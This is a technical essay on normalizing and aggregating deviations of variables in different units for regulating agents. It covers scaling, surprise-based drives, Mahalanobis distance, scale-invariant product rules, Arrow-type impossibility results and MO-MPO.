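$$\hat f_i = \frac{f_i - f_i^{\text{ideal}}}{f_i^{\text{nadir}} - f_i^{\text{ideal}}}$$

The ideal value is the best attainable one. The nadir value is the worst among the options that no other option beats on every variable. The patient with a temperature of 39 °C and a glucose level of 3 mmol/L is 2 °C and 2 mmol/L away from the set points. If deviations can range from 0 to 5 °C for temperature and from 0 to 4 mmol/L for glucose, dividing by these ranges gives scaled deviations of 2/5 = 0.4 and 2/4 = 0.5.

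*Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (2026) points out that the true ideal and nadir values are unknown in real applications, so algorithms approximate them. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) describes using either the largest value met so far in training or the larger value in the latest pair of options. If a regulating agent uses the largest value so far, one faulty sensor reading that puts a glucose deviation at 40 mmol/L makes every later glucose deviation look a tenth of its proper size. Using the latest pair instead changes the scale at every decision.

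A running normalization updates the mean and standard deviation as data arrive. The best-known version is PopArt, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, designed for agents that learn to play Atari games. An earlier agent had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, worth up to 1,600 points, counted no more than a single point in Pong. PopArt instead normalizes each learning target $Y_t$ (a number the network is trying to predict) with

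$$\mu_t = (1-\beta)\mu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta)\nu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \nu_t - \mu_t^2$$

where $\beta$ sets how fast old data fade. Suppose $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and a target of 50 arrives. The mean rises to 5 and the standard deviation to about 15, so the normalized target is (50 − 5)/15 ≈ 3. Two targets that differ by 1 are now only 0.07 apart.

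PopArt then adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions in the original units unchanged, so it helps the agent learn without changing what the agent prefers. An agent that predicts its temperature and glucose penalties separately can learn both well with PopArt. But if it adds the predictions in their original units, switching glucose from mmol/L to mg/dL still multiplies the weight of its squared deviations by 324. To change the trade-off, the designer has to put the normalized quantities into the drive.

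### Drive as surprise

Keramati and Gutkin offer a reason to take scales from observed variation. They suppose that evolution has confined each species to a limited set of bodily states, and write $p(H)$ for the probability of finding an animal in state $H$. The surprise of a state is $-\ln p(H)$, which is high for rare states. They propose that drive, $D(H)$, is equivalent to surprise, with $p(H)$ proportional to $e^{-D(H)}$.

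If the variables are independent and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on its set point, the probability density of a state is

$$p(H) = \prod_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(h_i - h_i^*)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln p(H) = \sum_i \frac{(h_i - h_i^*)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \sum_i \ln\left(\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

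The first part is half the sum of the squared normalized deviations, and it has no units. Changing a unit shifts the second part by the same amount for every state, so the change can't affect a choice as long as the standard deviations stay fixed.

Suppose the healthy standard deviations are 0.4 °C and 0.5 mmol/L. Cooling the patient by 1 °C reduces surprise by 12.5 − 3.1 = 9.4, and eating reduces it by 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the agent cools the patient. The cooled state is about 11,800 times as likely as the current one, and the fed state is about 1,800 times as likely.

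If drive is the plain sum of squared deviations, $e^{-D}$ describes Gaussian variables, each with a standard deviation of 0.71 in whatever units it is measured. For glucose in mg/dL, that is about 0.04 mmol/L, which is far too small for a real animal. Calling drive "surprise" doesn't supply the scales, so somebody still has to measure the variances and put them into the formula.

### Correlated variables

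Bodily variables rarely vary independently. *Complex systems dynamics in aging* gives the example of height and weight. American adults 194 cm tall are about as rare as those 140 cm tall, but a weight of 133 kg is much rarer at 140 cm than at 194 cm. Scoring height and weight separately would miss this difference.

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of such correlations:

$$D_M = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top} S^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

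The matrix $S$ holds the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. For correlated Gaussian variables, surprise is half of $D_M^2$ plus a constant. Units still cancel, because a new unit changes $S$ and the deviations together. For two variables with z-scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the squared distance is

$$D_M^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

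If $\rho = 0.8$ and both z-scores are 2, the squared distance is 4.4, only slightly more than the 4 for a single deviation of that size. If one z-score is 2 and the other is −2, the squared distance is 40.

Alan Cohen and colleagues introduced this distance as a measure of dysregulation, the age-related loss of the body's ability to keep itself stable. Li and colleagues grouped the 37 markers into six systems, such as electrolytes, lipids and immune function, and applied the measure to nearly 33,000 people. Dysregulation rose with age in most systems. In the two studies with mortality data, more unusual bodily states also went with a higher risk of death, usually about 30% higher for each extra unit at a given age.

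An agent that minimizes the distance may still misjudge some situations. *Robust Physiological Metrics From Sparsely Sampled Networks* explains that Euclidean distance double-counts redundant markers, and that Mahalanobis distance corrects this by giving them less weight. This correction is appropriate when two readings reflect the same underlying problem. But if a robot's motor and battery both overheat on hot days, Mahalanobis distance treats their joint overheating as less serious because the two are correlated, even though both parts wear out.

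### Precision weighting

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats action as a way to make sensations match predictions. An animal predicts that its temperature will be near 37 °C, and a fever is a prediction error that it can correct by cooling down. The theory weights each error by its precision, which is one over the variance. The surprise formula does the same by multiplying each squared deviation by $1/(2\sigma_i^2)$.

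*Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026) shows that precision weighting, which weights observations by their inverse variance, gives the most efficient linear estimate of a common mean, provided the variances are known or consistently estimated. For example, if one thermometer reads 39.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and another reads 38.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the best combined estimate is 38.9 °C.

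However, this result applies to several measurements of the same quantity. Temperature and glucose are different quantities, so the theorem can't be used to decide how much each one matters. The variance in the surprise formula is the spread of states in which the species can live. If a designer used sensor noise instead, a variable would count for less merely because its sensor was noisier.

### Does every variable deserve an equal say?

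Philosophers have an argument for equalizing variance that doesn't depend on biology. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory scores the available options in arbitrary units, so the person can't just add the scores. They propose that theories in which the person has equal confidence should have equal influence on the decision.

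A theory's scores can be treated as coordinates, so a theory that scores two options −4 and 1 is the point (−4, 1). Theories that score all options alike lie on the diagonal line and have no influence, so a theory's distance from that line measures its influence. The point (−4, 1) is five times as far from the line as (3, 4). This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation gives every theory the same influence.

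The result depends on how distance is defined. If distance is the largest difference on any one option, the same argument leads to equal ranges, as in min-max scaling. The paper rejects equal ranges with an example. Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is as bad as ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad under the second theory as that worst outcome is under the first, so she must not lie to a murderer to save her family. A second argument equalizes how much each theory gains, by its own standards, from a small increase in the person's confidence in it. This also leads to equal variance, which the paper tentatively prefers.

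The mathematics carries over fairly well to regulated variables. Penalties take the place of scores, so the designer should equalize their spread. If a variable is Gaussian around its set point with standard deviation $\sigma$, its squared deviation $d^2$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2$. Dividing $d^2$ by this gives $d^2/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2)$, which ranks options exactly as squared z-scores do.

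The argument for an equal say applies less well to set-point variables. It rests on neutrality between theories when one doesn't know which is true, but a designer knows that temperature and glucose both matter and wants to know how much. The paper discusses the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and this objection is stronger for a temperature. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that equally unusual states aren't equally dangerous, since dysregulation of the blood and liver systems predicted death more strongly than dysregulation of the other systems.

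In a more speculative footnote, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that their method could combine goods with no common measure of value, such as human welfare and the environment. This is probably the method's best use in engineering too. If a building controller has to balance noise against glare and nobody can say how they compare, scaling both to equal variance is a more defensible default than using the sensors' units.

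### The sample determines the scale

A standard deviation depends on the sample. In Li and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of vitamin B12 is 307 among the older women and 2,218 in a survey of the general US population. A reading 614 above the set point is therefore 2 standard deviations away on the first scale and 0.28 on the second, where its squared penalty is 52 times smaller. The survey's mean is only 641 and levels can't be negative, so a few extremely high readings probably produce most of that spread. Li and colleagues transformed such skewed variables, for example by taking logarithms, before scaling them. If a designer skipped this step, B12 could have almost no effect on the agent's total penalty.

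The problem is worse when the sample consists of the agent's current options. If the patient can only cool or eat, min-max scaling gives each option a 0 on one variable and a 1 on the other, so the totals are equal however severe the fever is. Equalizing variance over the two options also produces a tie.

Adding a third option can break the tie between cooling and eating even if the agent doesn't take it. Suppose the patient could also take a long walk in the sun to a larger meal, which would leave deviations of 4 °C and 0 mmol/L. With min-max scaling, the totals are 1 for cooling, 0.58 for eating and 1 for the walk, so the agent eats. If the third option is instead an ice bath that leaves deviations of 0 °C and 4 mmol/L, the totals are 0.93 for cooling, 1 for eating and 1 for the bath, so the agent cools. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalization can avoid this kind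 of dependence on options the agent doesn't take if it always selects Pareto outcomes (those that no other outcome improves on one scale without being worse on another) and doesn't let one scale dictate the result.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend normalizing over all the situations the decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each was at the outset. This allows some decisions to matter more than others and prevents cycles, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They accept that this method is much harder to apply. A robot would have to estimate how its variables behave in summers, breakdowns and busy seasons it may not have been through yet.

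### Small variation can come from good control

A variable may vary little because its deviations are harmful, because it is easy to control, or because nothing has disturbed it. Suppose an air conditioner holds a storeroom's humidity at 45% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. A rise of half a point is then 5 standard deviations, as is a 2 °C fever if body temperature has a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. An agent that relies on z-scores would penalize both equally, although the humidity change is harmless.

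When a variable in an animal's body varies little, that is some evidence that large deviations would be harmful, because tight regulation uses energy and natural selection is unlikely to have maintained it unless it helped animals survive. The inference is much weaker for machines, which have no such history. Their past variation reflects the weather, the workload and the installed equipment.

Programmers already protect running normalization from very small variances. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) doesn't let the scale fall below 0.0001, and *Return-based Scaling* (2021) uses a minimum of 0.001. These limits prevent numerical problems. But if a designer applied one to raw sensor readings, the scaling would again depend on the choice of units, since 0.001 kilometres is a much longer distance than 0.001 metres.

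### When neglect lowers a variable's weight

A more serious problem can arise if the agent updates the variances while it acts. Suppose that random disturbances with a variance of 1 hit a variable at every step, and that the agent removes a fraction $c$ of the current deviation each time. In the long run, the variance of the deviation is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1 - (1-c)^2}$$

| Share of the deviation removed each step | Long-run variance | Weight on squared deviation ($1/\sigma^2$) |
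|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 0.02 |

If the agent cuts its correction from 50% to 10%, perhaps because another variable needs attention, the weight falls to a quarter of its previous value. Correcting the variable is then worth less compared with other actions, so the agent may correct it even less, which lowers the weight again. This decline doesn't show up in the average normalized drive, because when the scale matches the variable's actual spread around its set point, the squared normalized deviation averages 1 in every row of the table.

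The result depends on whether the agent keeps its set point when it measures variance around the running mean. Suppose the neglected variable settles at 39 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If the agent keeps its set point of 37 °C, the fever is a deviation of 20 standard deviations, which gives the agent a strong reason to cool. If it also replaces the set point with the running mean, the deviation is zero and the fever adds nothing to the drive. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents of this general type, which are rewarded for being in states that are probable given their recent history. The agents learned to play Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling without any task reward, but they have no fixed set points to return to.

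The idea that neglect and variance feed each other still needs testing on an agent that regulates several variables. The closest experimental evidence comes from Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained networks to predict both a value and its variance, using a loss that divides each squared error by the predicted variance. Where a network fitted the data badly, it predicted a high variance, which reduced the weight of those data and slowed improvement. One network still hadn't fitted a simple sine wave after ten million updates, but it reached the best fit in about 100,000 when trained on plain squared error.

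In a dataset about objects sliding and colliding, the points that the network ignored were the most important to predict, because they captured the physical interactions. Seitzer and colleagues reduced the problem by weakening the weighting, and generally got the best balance of accuracy and uncertainty estimates when they divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance. These weights apply to data points in a prediction task, so the study supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it would harm a regulating agent. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) describes a method closer to regulation, in which each task has its own learned uncertainty and difficult tasks get less weight.

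The full surprise formula contains a partial safeguard, because its $\ln \sigma$ term rises with the variance. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) includes this term in the SMiRL reward for independent Gaussian variables. The term adds 0.69 to the surprise whenever a variable's standard deviation doubles. But it adds the same amount for a rise from 0.5 to 1 °C as for one from 2 to 4 °C, which is far more dangerous. Ordinary running normalization omits the term. Seitzer and colleagues' loss included it, but the badly fitted data still had little effect on their networks' training.

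### Fixing the scale on a healthy reference

A simpler remedy is to measure the variances once, while the system is working well, and keep them fixed. Li and colleagues took means and standard deviations from the younger people in each study, such as those under 45 in the US survey, and moving the age limits by up to five years made no qualitative difference. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) freezes its statistics when training a language model because they would otherwise shift as the model changed. An engineer could do the same with data from a supervised trial period. If the healthy standard deviation of temperature is 0.4 °C, each squared degree keeps a weight of 6.25 however long the agent neglects temperature, so the loop can't start.

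Somebody still has to decide which people or which months count as healthy. The older women's study had no participants under 65, so its reference group was women aged 65 to 74. A new type of robot has no healthy population to use as a reference. Even a good reference group shows what is normal, which may not be healthy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the population average is an imperfect stand-in for a healthy state, and suggest that values based on the risk of death at each age would ideally replace it.

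## The case for aggregation rules that do not depend on units

Tolerances and standard deviations are both scales that somebody has to supply. A designer could avoid supplying a scale by using an aggregation rule that ranks the options in the same order whatever the units. The simplest such rule multiplies the deviations instead of adding them.

For the patient with a 2 °C fever and a glucose shortage of 2 mmol/L, the product of the two deviations is 4. Cooling by 1 °C reduces it to 1 × 2 = 2, and eating reduces it to 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the agent eats. With temperature in Fahrenheit the two results are 3.6 and 1.8, and with glucose in mg/dL instead they are 36 and 18. The agent eats in all three cases, because a change of unit multiplies the product for every option by the same factor.

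### The invariance requirement

Economists worked out most of the theory behind such rules, because they faced the same problem when adding up the welfare of different people, which has no common unit. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys this work and notes that its framework also fits decisions with several objectives.

Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are two options, each described by one number per variable, and that $x \succeq y$ means the rule ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$. The rule is scale-invariant if, for all positive factors $k_1, \dots, k_n$,

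$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \succeq (y_1, \dots, y_n) \iff (k_1x_1, \dots, k_nx_n) \succeq (k_1y_1, \dots, k_ny_n)$$

Each factor is a change of unit for one variable. The factors are independent, since switching temperature to Fahrenheit doesn't require changing the unit for glucose. A scale-invariant rule meets this condition without any conversion, but dividing by a tolerance meets it only if someone converts the tolerance too.

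Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* calls an index meaningful if its ranking stays the same under every permitted change of scale. His example uses Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotonnes. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255. Measuring phosphorus in units of 100 tonnes changes its figures to 3,060 and 3,100, and the mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. (Welsch describes the new unit as 100 kilograms, but his figures fit 100 tonnes.) The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, falls in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 and from 801.6 to 787.4.

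### With positive values, only a product works

The geometric mean and its weighted versions turn out to be the only rules of this kind, under fairly mild conditions. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, assume that every value is positive, that each variable has a true zero and its own unit, and that the ranking is continuous, so that tiny changes never make it jump. They also assume that an option which is better on every variable ranks higher. The ranking must then follow a weighted product:

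$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\lambda_i}, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where at least one exponent is above zero. If an improvement in just one variable must also count as an improvement, all the exponents have to be positive. For penalties, where smaller numbers are better, the same result holds with the ranking reversed.

Welsch reports the same result for masses of pollutants, from his paper with Udo Ebert, *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004). *On the possible merging functions* (Aczél and Roberts, 1989) studies the related question of which functions can merge several people's numerical judgements made on ratio, interval or ordinal scales.

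d'Aspremont and Gevers prove the product result by taking logarithms. Multiplying a value by $k$ adds $\ln k$ to its logarithm, so the ranking has to survive the addition of any constant to each variable's logarithm. It can then depend only on the differences between the two options' logarithms, which means on the ratios between their values. If halving the fever makes up for tripling the glucose shortage in one situation, it must do so in every situation, because a change of units can turn any pair of positive deviations into any other. Trade-offs that are the same everywhere produce straight lines of equally good options, so the ranking follows a weighted sum of logarithms:

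$$\sum_i \lambda_i \ln x_i$$

This is the logarithm of the weighted product.

The theorem doesn't determine the exponents, so somebody still has to decide how important each variable is. But an exponent doesn't change with the units, so it expresses importance without a hidden choice of scale. If temperature has an exponent of 2 and glucose an exponent of 1, halving the fever counts as much as cutting the glucose shortage to a quarter of its size.

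### With arbitrary zeros, one variable decides

The result is much worse when each variable has an arbitrary zero as well as an arbitrary unit. d'Aspremont and Gevers consider rules that can handle any combination of values, compare two options using only the values of those two, and prefer an option that is better on every variable. If such a rule must also be unaffected by separate changes to each variable's zero and unit, it is what economists call a dictatorship, in which one variable decides every comparison where the options differ on it.

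Because the zeros are arbitrary, the rule must follow a weighted sum, by the same argument as before but without the logarithms. Suppose that temperature and glucose both have positive weights, and that one option is better for temperature and the other for glucose. A small enough unit for glucose puts the option that is better for glucose ahead, and a large enough unit puts the other ahead. The ranking must not depend on the unit, so one of the weights must be zero.

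Welsch notes that a single variable with an arbitrary zero is enough to cause the problem. Some water-quality indices combine temperature with masses of pollutants, which he concludes can't be done meaningfully.

Deviations from a set point have a true zero, but many of the quantities that an agent compares can be negative. Weymark and Tsui show that if values of either sign are possible, a continuous scale-invariant ranking must again let one variable decide. This affects an agent that judges actions by the changes they cause, such as bringing glucose 1.5 mmol/L closer to its set point while adding 0.2 °C of fever. Changing the units can turn this trade-off into any other in which glucose improves and temperature worsens, but a change of zero stays zero. The agent must therefore accept all such trade-offs or reject all of them, regardless of their sizes.

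### The Nash product needs a baseline

The mathematician John Nash found a way around the problem of arbitrary zeros in his 1950 theory of bargaining. Each party $i$ receives a utility $u_i$ from a proposed deal and $d_i$ if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes

$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$$

Moving the zero of a utility scale cancels in the subtraction, and changing its unit multiplies the product for every deal by the same factor, so neither changes the ranking of deals. The rule avoids dictatorship because it uses the fallback values $d_i$, which shift along with the utilities, as well as the utilities of the two options being compared.

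*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats bargaining as a reinforcement learning problem with several objectives. It notes that designers must specify a fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit.

*Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) cites the United Nations' Human Development Index as an example of a geometric average, which it describes as more robust to rescaling than an arithmetic one. The index still depends on the choice of baseline, because it subtracts a minimum from each component before averaging. The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years, so a rise from 60 to 70 years counts as a rise from 40 to 50, or 25%. With a minimum of zero, it would count as 17%. The choice of minimum therefore affects how much a gain in life expectancy counts compared with a gain in schooling or income.

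An aggregation rule that doesn't depend on units can still depend on other arbitrary choices about how to measure a variable. Suppose two people divide a pie, and one values a share $x$ at $x$ while the other, who is more averse to risk, values the remaining share at $\sqrt{1-x}$. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the Nash product as $x\sqrt{1-x}$, which is largest at $x = 2/3$. The more cautious person gets only a third of the pie because the square root halves the exponent on that person's share. Similarly, a designer who squares one variable's margin before multiplying doubles that variable's importance.

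Recent work on machine learning uses Nash's idea to set weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes weights of the form

$$\omega_i \propto \frac{1}{V_i - n_i + \delta}$$

where $V_i$ is the expected return on objective $i$, $n_i$ is a poor reference value for it, and $\delta$ is a small constant for stability. Apart from $\delta$, this is the slope of the logarithm of the Nash product. But $\delta$ is in the objective's own unit, so it brings the scale back. A constant of 0.1 reduces the weight by a sixth when the margin is 0.5 mmol/L, and by about 1% when the same margin is written as 9 mg/dL. The paper lists these weights among several nonlinear methods that failed in its experiments.

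*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a method for training language models on several rewards, in which the baseline is the model before the update. Each reward $m$ has a gradient $g_m$, the direction in which to adjust the model to increase that reward. The method looks for weights $\alpha_m$ such that

$$\alpha_m\, g_m \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j g_j \approx 1 \quad \text{for every } m$$

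If one reward is multiplied by 10, its gradient grows tenfold and its weight falls to a tenth, so the update stays the same. However, the algorithm keeps the weights between fixed limits for numerical stability. If a reward is measured in a very large or very small unit, its weight can reach one of these limits, and the update then depends on the unit.

### "Worst" presupposes a common scale

A rule that ignores the total and always corrects the largest deviation also depends on units. The patient's deviations are both 2 in °C and mmol/L, so neither is larger. With temperature in Fahrenheit, the fever is 3.6, so the agent cools. With glucose in mg/dL, the shortage is 36, so the agent eats.

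This rule needs less information than a sum. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, applying any increasing function to the values doesn't change which is worst, as long as the function is the same for every variable. A designer would have to say whether a given fever is worse than a given glucose shortage, but not by how much. That is still a comparison across variables, which units alone can't settle.

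The term "scale invariance" can hide this requirement. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, fine-tune language models for several objectives, such as safety and helpfulness, by combining the rewards $r_i$ with the formula

$$r = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i r_i^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

When $p = 1$, the weighted power mean is a weighted average, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest reward. Scale invariance is one of the axioms that lead to this family, but in general it holds only when every reward is multiplied by the same factor. If each reward is multiplied by a different factor, the ranking stays the same only in the limit as $p$ approaches 0, which gives the weighted geometric mean. *MPO* (2025), which maximizes the smallest of several rewards for a language model, normalizes each reward before comparing them.

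### Products fail at the set point

Multiplying deviations works badly when a variable reaches its set point, which is what a regulating agent is trying to achieve. Suppose a larger meal brings the patient's glucose exactly to its set point of 5 mmol/L. The glucose deviation is then zero, so the product is zero whether the patient's temperature is 37, 39 or 42 °C, and the agent has no reason to treat a fever.

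Multiplying the deviations distorts the agent's priorities even before any variable reaches its set point. Reducing a glucose deviation from 0.02 to 0.01 mmol/L halves the product, as does reducing a fever from 4 to 2 °C above the set point. If glucose is easier to adjust, the agent will spend its time making tiny corrections to it.

A product of deviations also favours uneven results. A temperature 4 °C too high with a glucose deviation of 0.1 mmol/L scores 0.4, which is better than the score of 1 for deviations of 1 °C and 1 mmol/L. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge credit the geometric mean with penalizing inequality among the components, and Welsch calls it relatively prudent for a similar reason, but this applies to quantities that one wants to increase. When an agent minimizes a product of deviations, one very small deviation can offset a very large one.

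Adding a constant to each deviation would stop the product from reaching zero, but the constant would need a unit. Weymark and Tsui prove that once values of zero are possible, no continuous ranking can be scale-invariant and also count every improvement in a single variable as an improvement. A regulating agent needs to count every such improvement, because cooling a feverish patient is worthwhile even when glucose is on target.

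### Safety margins bring limits back

One can avoid the zero at the set point by multiplying what remains of each variable's safety margin. If $L_i$ is the largest deviation that the body can survive, the agent maximizes

$$\prod_i \left(L_i - |d_i|\right)$$

This is a Nash product whose baseline is the limit of survival. Suppose the limits are 5 °C and 4 mmol/L from the set points. The patient's margins are 3 °C and 2 mmol/L, and their product is 6. Cooling raises it to 4 × 2 = 8 and eating raises it to 3 × 3.5 = 10.5, so the agent eats. If a more cautious physician sets the temperature limit at 3 °C from the set point, cooling gives 2 × 2 = 4 and eating gives 1 × 3.5 = 3.5, so the agent cools.

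The limits therefore determine how deviations in different variables are weighed against each other, as the tolerances did before. Dividing each margin by its limit doesn't change the ranking and gives $1 - |d_i|/L_i$, which is Derringer and Suich's desirability score with an exponent of 1. For small deviations, the logarithm of this score is close to $-|d_i|/L_i$, so near the set points the agent minimizes the sum of the deviations, each divided by its limit. With limits of 5 °C and 4 mmol/L, it treats 1 °C as equivalent to 0.8 mmol/L.

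Far from the set point, the product of margins has an advantage over a plain sum of deviations, because a further tenth of a degree matters more as the margin shrinks. If the limit is 5 °C, that tenth lowers the score by 20% at a deviation of 4.5 °C, compared with 2% at the set point. But the formula fails beyond the limits. At deviations of 6 °C and 4.5 mmol/L, the margins are −1 and −0.5, which multiply to a positive score of 0.5, so the designer needs a separate rule for that region.

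### A number without units can still have the wrong scale

Another way to remove the units is to divide each value by its set point and take the logarithm, $\ln(x_i/x_i^*)$. The result is 0 at the set point, treats doubling and halving as equally large deviations, and doesn't change with the unit as long as the scale has a true zero, which for temperature means using kelvin.

If the set point for body temperature is 310 K (about 37 °C), warming to 315 K (about 42 °C) gives a deviation of $\ln(315/310) = 0.016$. Halving blood glucose from its set point gives a deviation of magnitude 0.69. Both changes threaten the patient's life, but the second scores 43 times as much as the first, or nearly 1,900 times as much if the agent squares the deviations. An agent that adds these scores would neglect the fever even though the units cancel.

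For small deviations, $\ln(x_i/x_i^*)$ is close to $(x_i - x_i^*)/x_i^*$, so the logarithm scales each deviation by the set point. The agent behaves as if the tolerances were 310 K for temperature and 5 mmol/L for glucose. That may suit variables for which equal percentage changes do similar harm, such as the stocks of several spare parts. It doesn't suit body temperature, because the distance from absolute zero is unrelated to how much warming a person can survive.

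### Priority orders

A lexicographic rule compares options on one variable at a time, in order of priority, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. If temperature comes first, the agent compares two options on temperature and considers glucose only if they tie. The choice does not depend on units because it depends only on which option is better on each variable.

This rule violates continuity and is still close to a dictatorship. D'Aspremont and Gevers mention that applying the dictatorship theorem repeatedly leads to such an order, in which a second variable determines the ranking whenever two states tie on the first. With exact measurements, two states hardly ever tie on temperature, so if temperature comes first, the agent would let glucose fall to a fatal level to bring a fever down by another 0.01 °C.

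The usual remedy is to set a threshold, such as 0.5 °C from the set point, within which the temperature is good enough and the agent attends to glucose instead. Researchers have built learning agents that work this way, but the threshold is a dead band in degrees, so somebody has to choose it and convert it when the unit changes. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* adds that designers often can't choose such limits in advance, since it is hard to know how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task.

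Priority orders work better when ties are common. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains language models on several rewards, uses a gate for correctness. If final answers are graded only as right or wrong, many tie on correctness, so qualities such as clarity and efficiency can also count.

### Adding up ranks, and Arrow's theorem

An agent could also rank the options on each variable and add up the ranks, which is called the Borda rule. Ranks have no units, but they leave out how severe a deviation is. If the patient's only options are to cool down or eat, the two always tie, as they do under min-max scaling.

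An inferior third option can then determine which action the agent chooses. Suppose the patient could also use a weak fan, which would leave deviations of 1.5 °C and 2.1 mmol/L, both worse than with proper cooling. Cooling now ranks first for temperature and second for glucose, a total of 3. Eating ranks third for temperature and first for glucose, a total of 4, so the agent cools. If the extra option is instead a poor snack that leaves deviations of 2.1 °C and 1 mmol/L, eating totals 3 and cooling totals 4, so the agent eats.

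Comparing only two options at a time leads to a different problem. Welsch gives an example in which three pollutants have levels of 2, 6 and 3 in one period, 4, 4 and 4 in the next, and 1, 5 and 5 in the last. Two of the three measures get worse at each step, so adding ranks would suggest that pollution rose twice. But when the first and last periods are compared directly, the last is cleaner on two of the three measures. An agent that regulated three variables this way could cycle through the same states, preferring each new state to the one before.

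The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no adjustment to the method can remove all of these faults. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule that uses only their ranks on each variable must produce a consistent ranking for every possible combination of ranks, prefer an option that is better on every variable, and compare two options without reference to any others. Then one variable must be a "dictator", meaning that the rule always prefers the option that is better on that variable, whatever the other variables show. Adding up ranks over the whole list of options avoids this but lets other options affect the comparison, while comparing options in pairs avoids it but allows cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

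Recording how large the differences are on each variable doesn't help if nothing relates one variable's differences to another's. d'Aspremont and Gevers derive Arrow's result and the result for arbitrary zeros and units from the same proof. They also show that if every variable must count equally, the only possible ranking treats all states as equally good. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out sensible regulation, but an agent needs some information that links its variables in order to balance them.

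Welsch points out that influence from other options does little harm when the list of options is fixed, as in a ranking of a given set of countries. It is a bigger problem for a regulating agent, because its available actions change from moment to moment.

### Limiting each objective's influence on behaviour

In 2020 researchers at DeepMind proposed a different approach to mixed units in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, MO-MPO, works out how to change the agent's policy (the probability that it takes each action in each state) to improve each objective separately. It then combines these changes rather than the rewards.

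The agent first estimates a value $Q_k(s,a)$ for each objective $k$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then computes a separate improved policy $q_k$ for each objective, which makes actions with a high value more likely than they are now:

$$\frac{q_k(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)} \propto e^{Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the current policy, and $\eta_k$ controls how far the improved policy moves from it. The algorithm chooses $\eta_k$ so that the average distance over states equals a limit $\epsilon_k$ that the designer sets. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Finally, the agent fits one new policy to all the improved policies at once.

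Multiplying one objective's rewards by 20 also multiplies its $Q_k$ by 20. The algorithm then sets $\eta_k$ 20 times as large, so the improved policy stays the same. The designer states preferences through the limits $\epsilon_k$. An objective with a higher limit has more influence, and one with a limit of zero has none.

The researchers tested this in a simple problem with three actions and two objectives. With rewards of similar size, MO-MPO and an agent using a weighted sum made similar choices. When the researchers multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, the weighted-sum agent switched to the best action for that objective, even when its weight was 0.1 and the other objective's was 0.9. MO-MPO's choices didn't change. In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. After the researchers multiplied the energy penalty by 10, the MO-MPO agents still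 ran well, but the weighted-sum agents did not.

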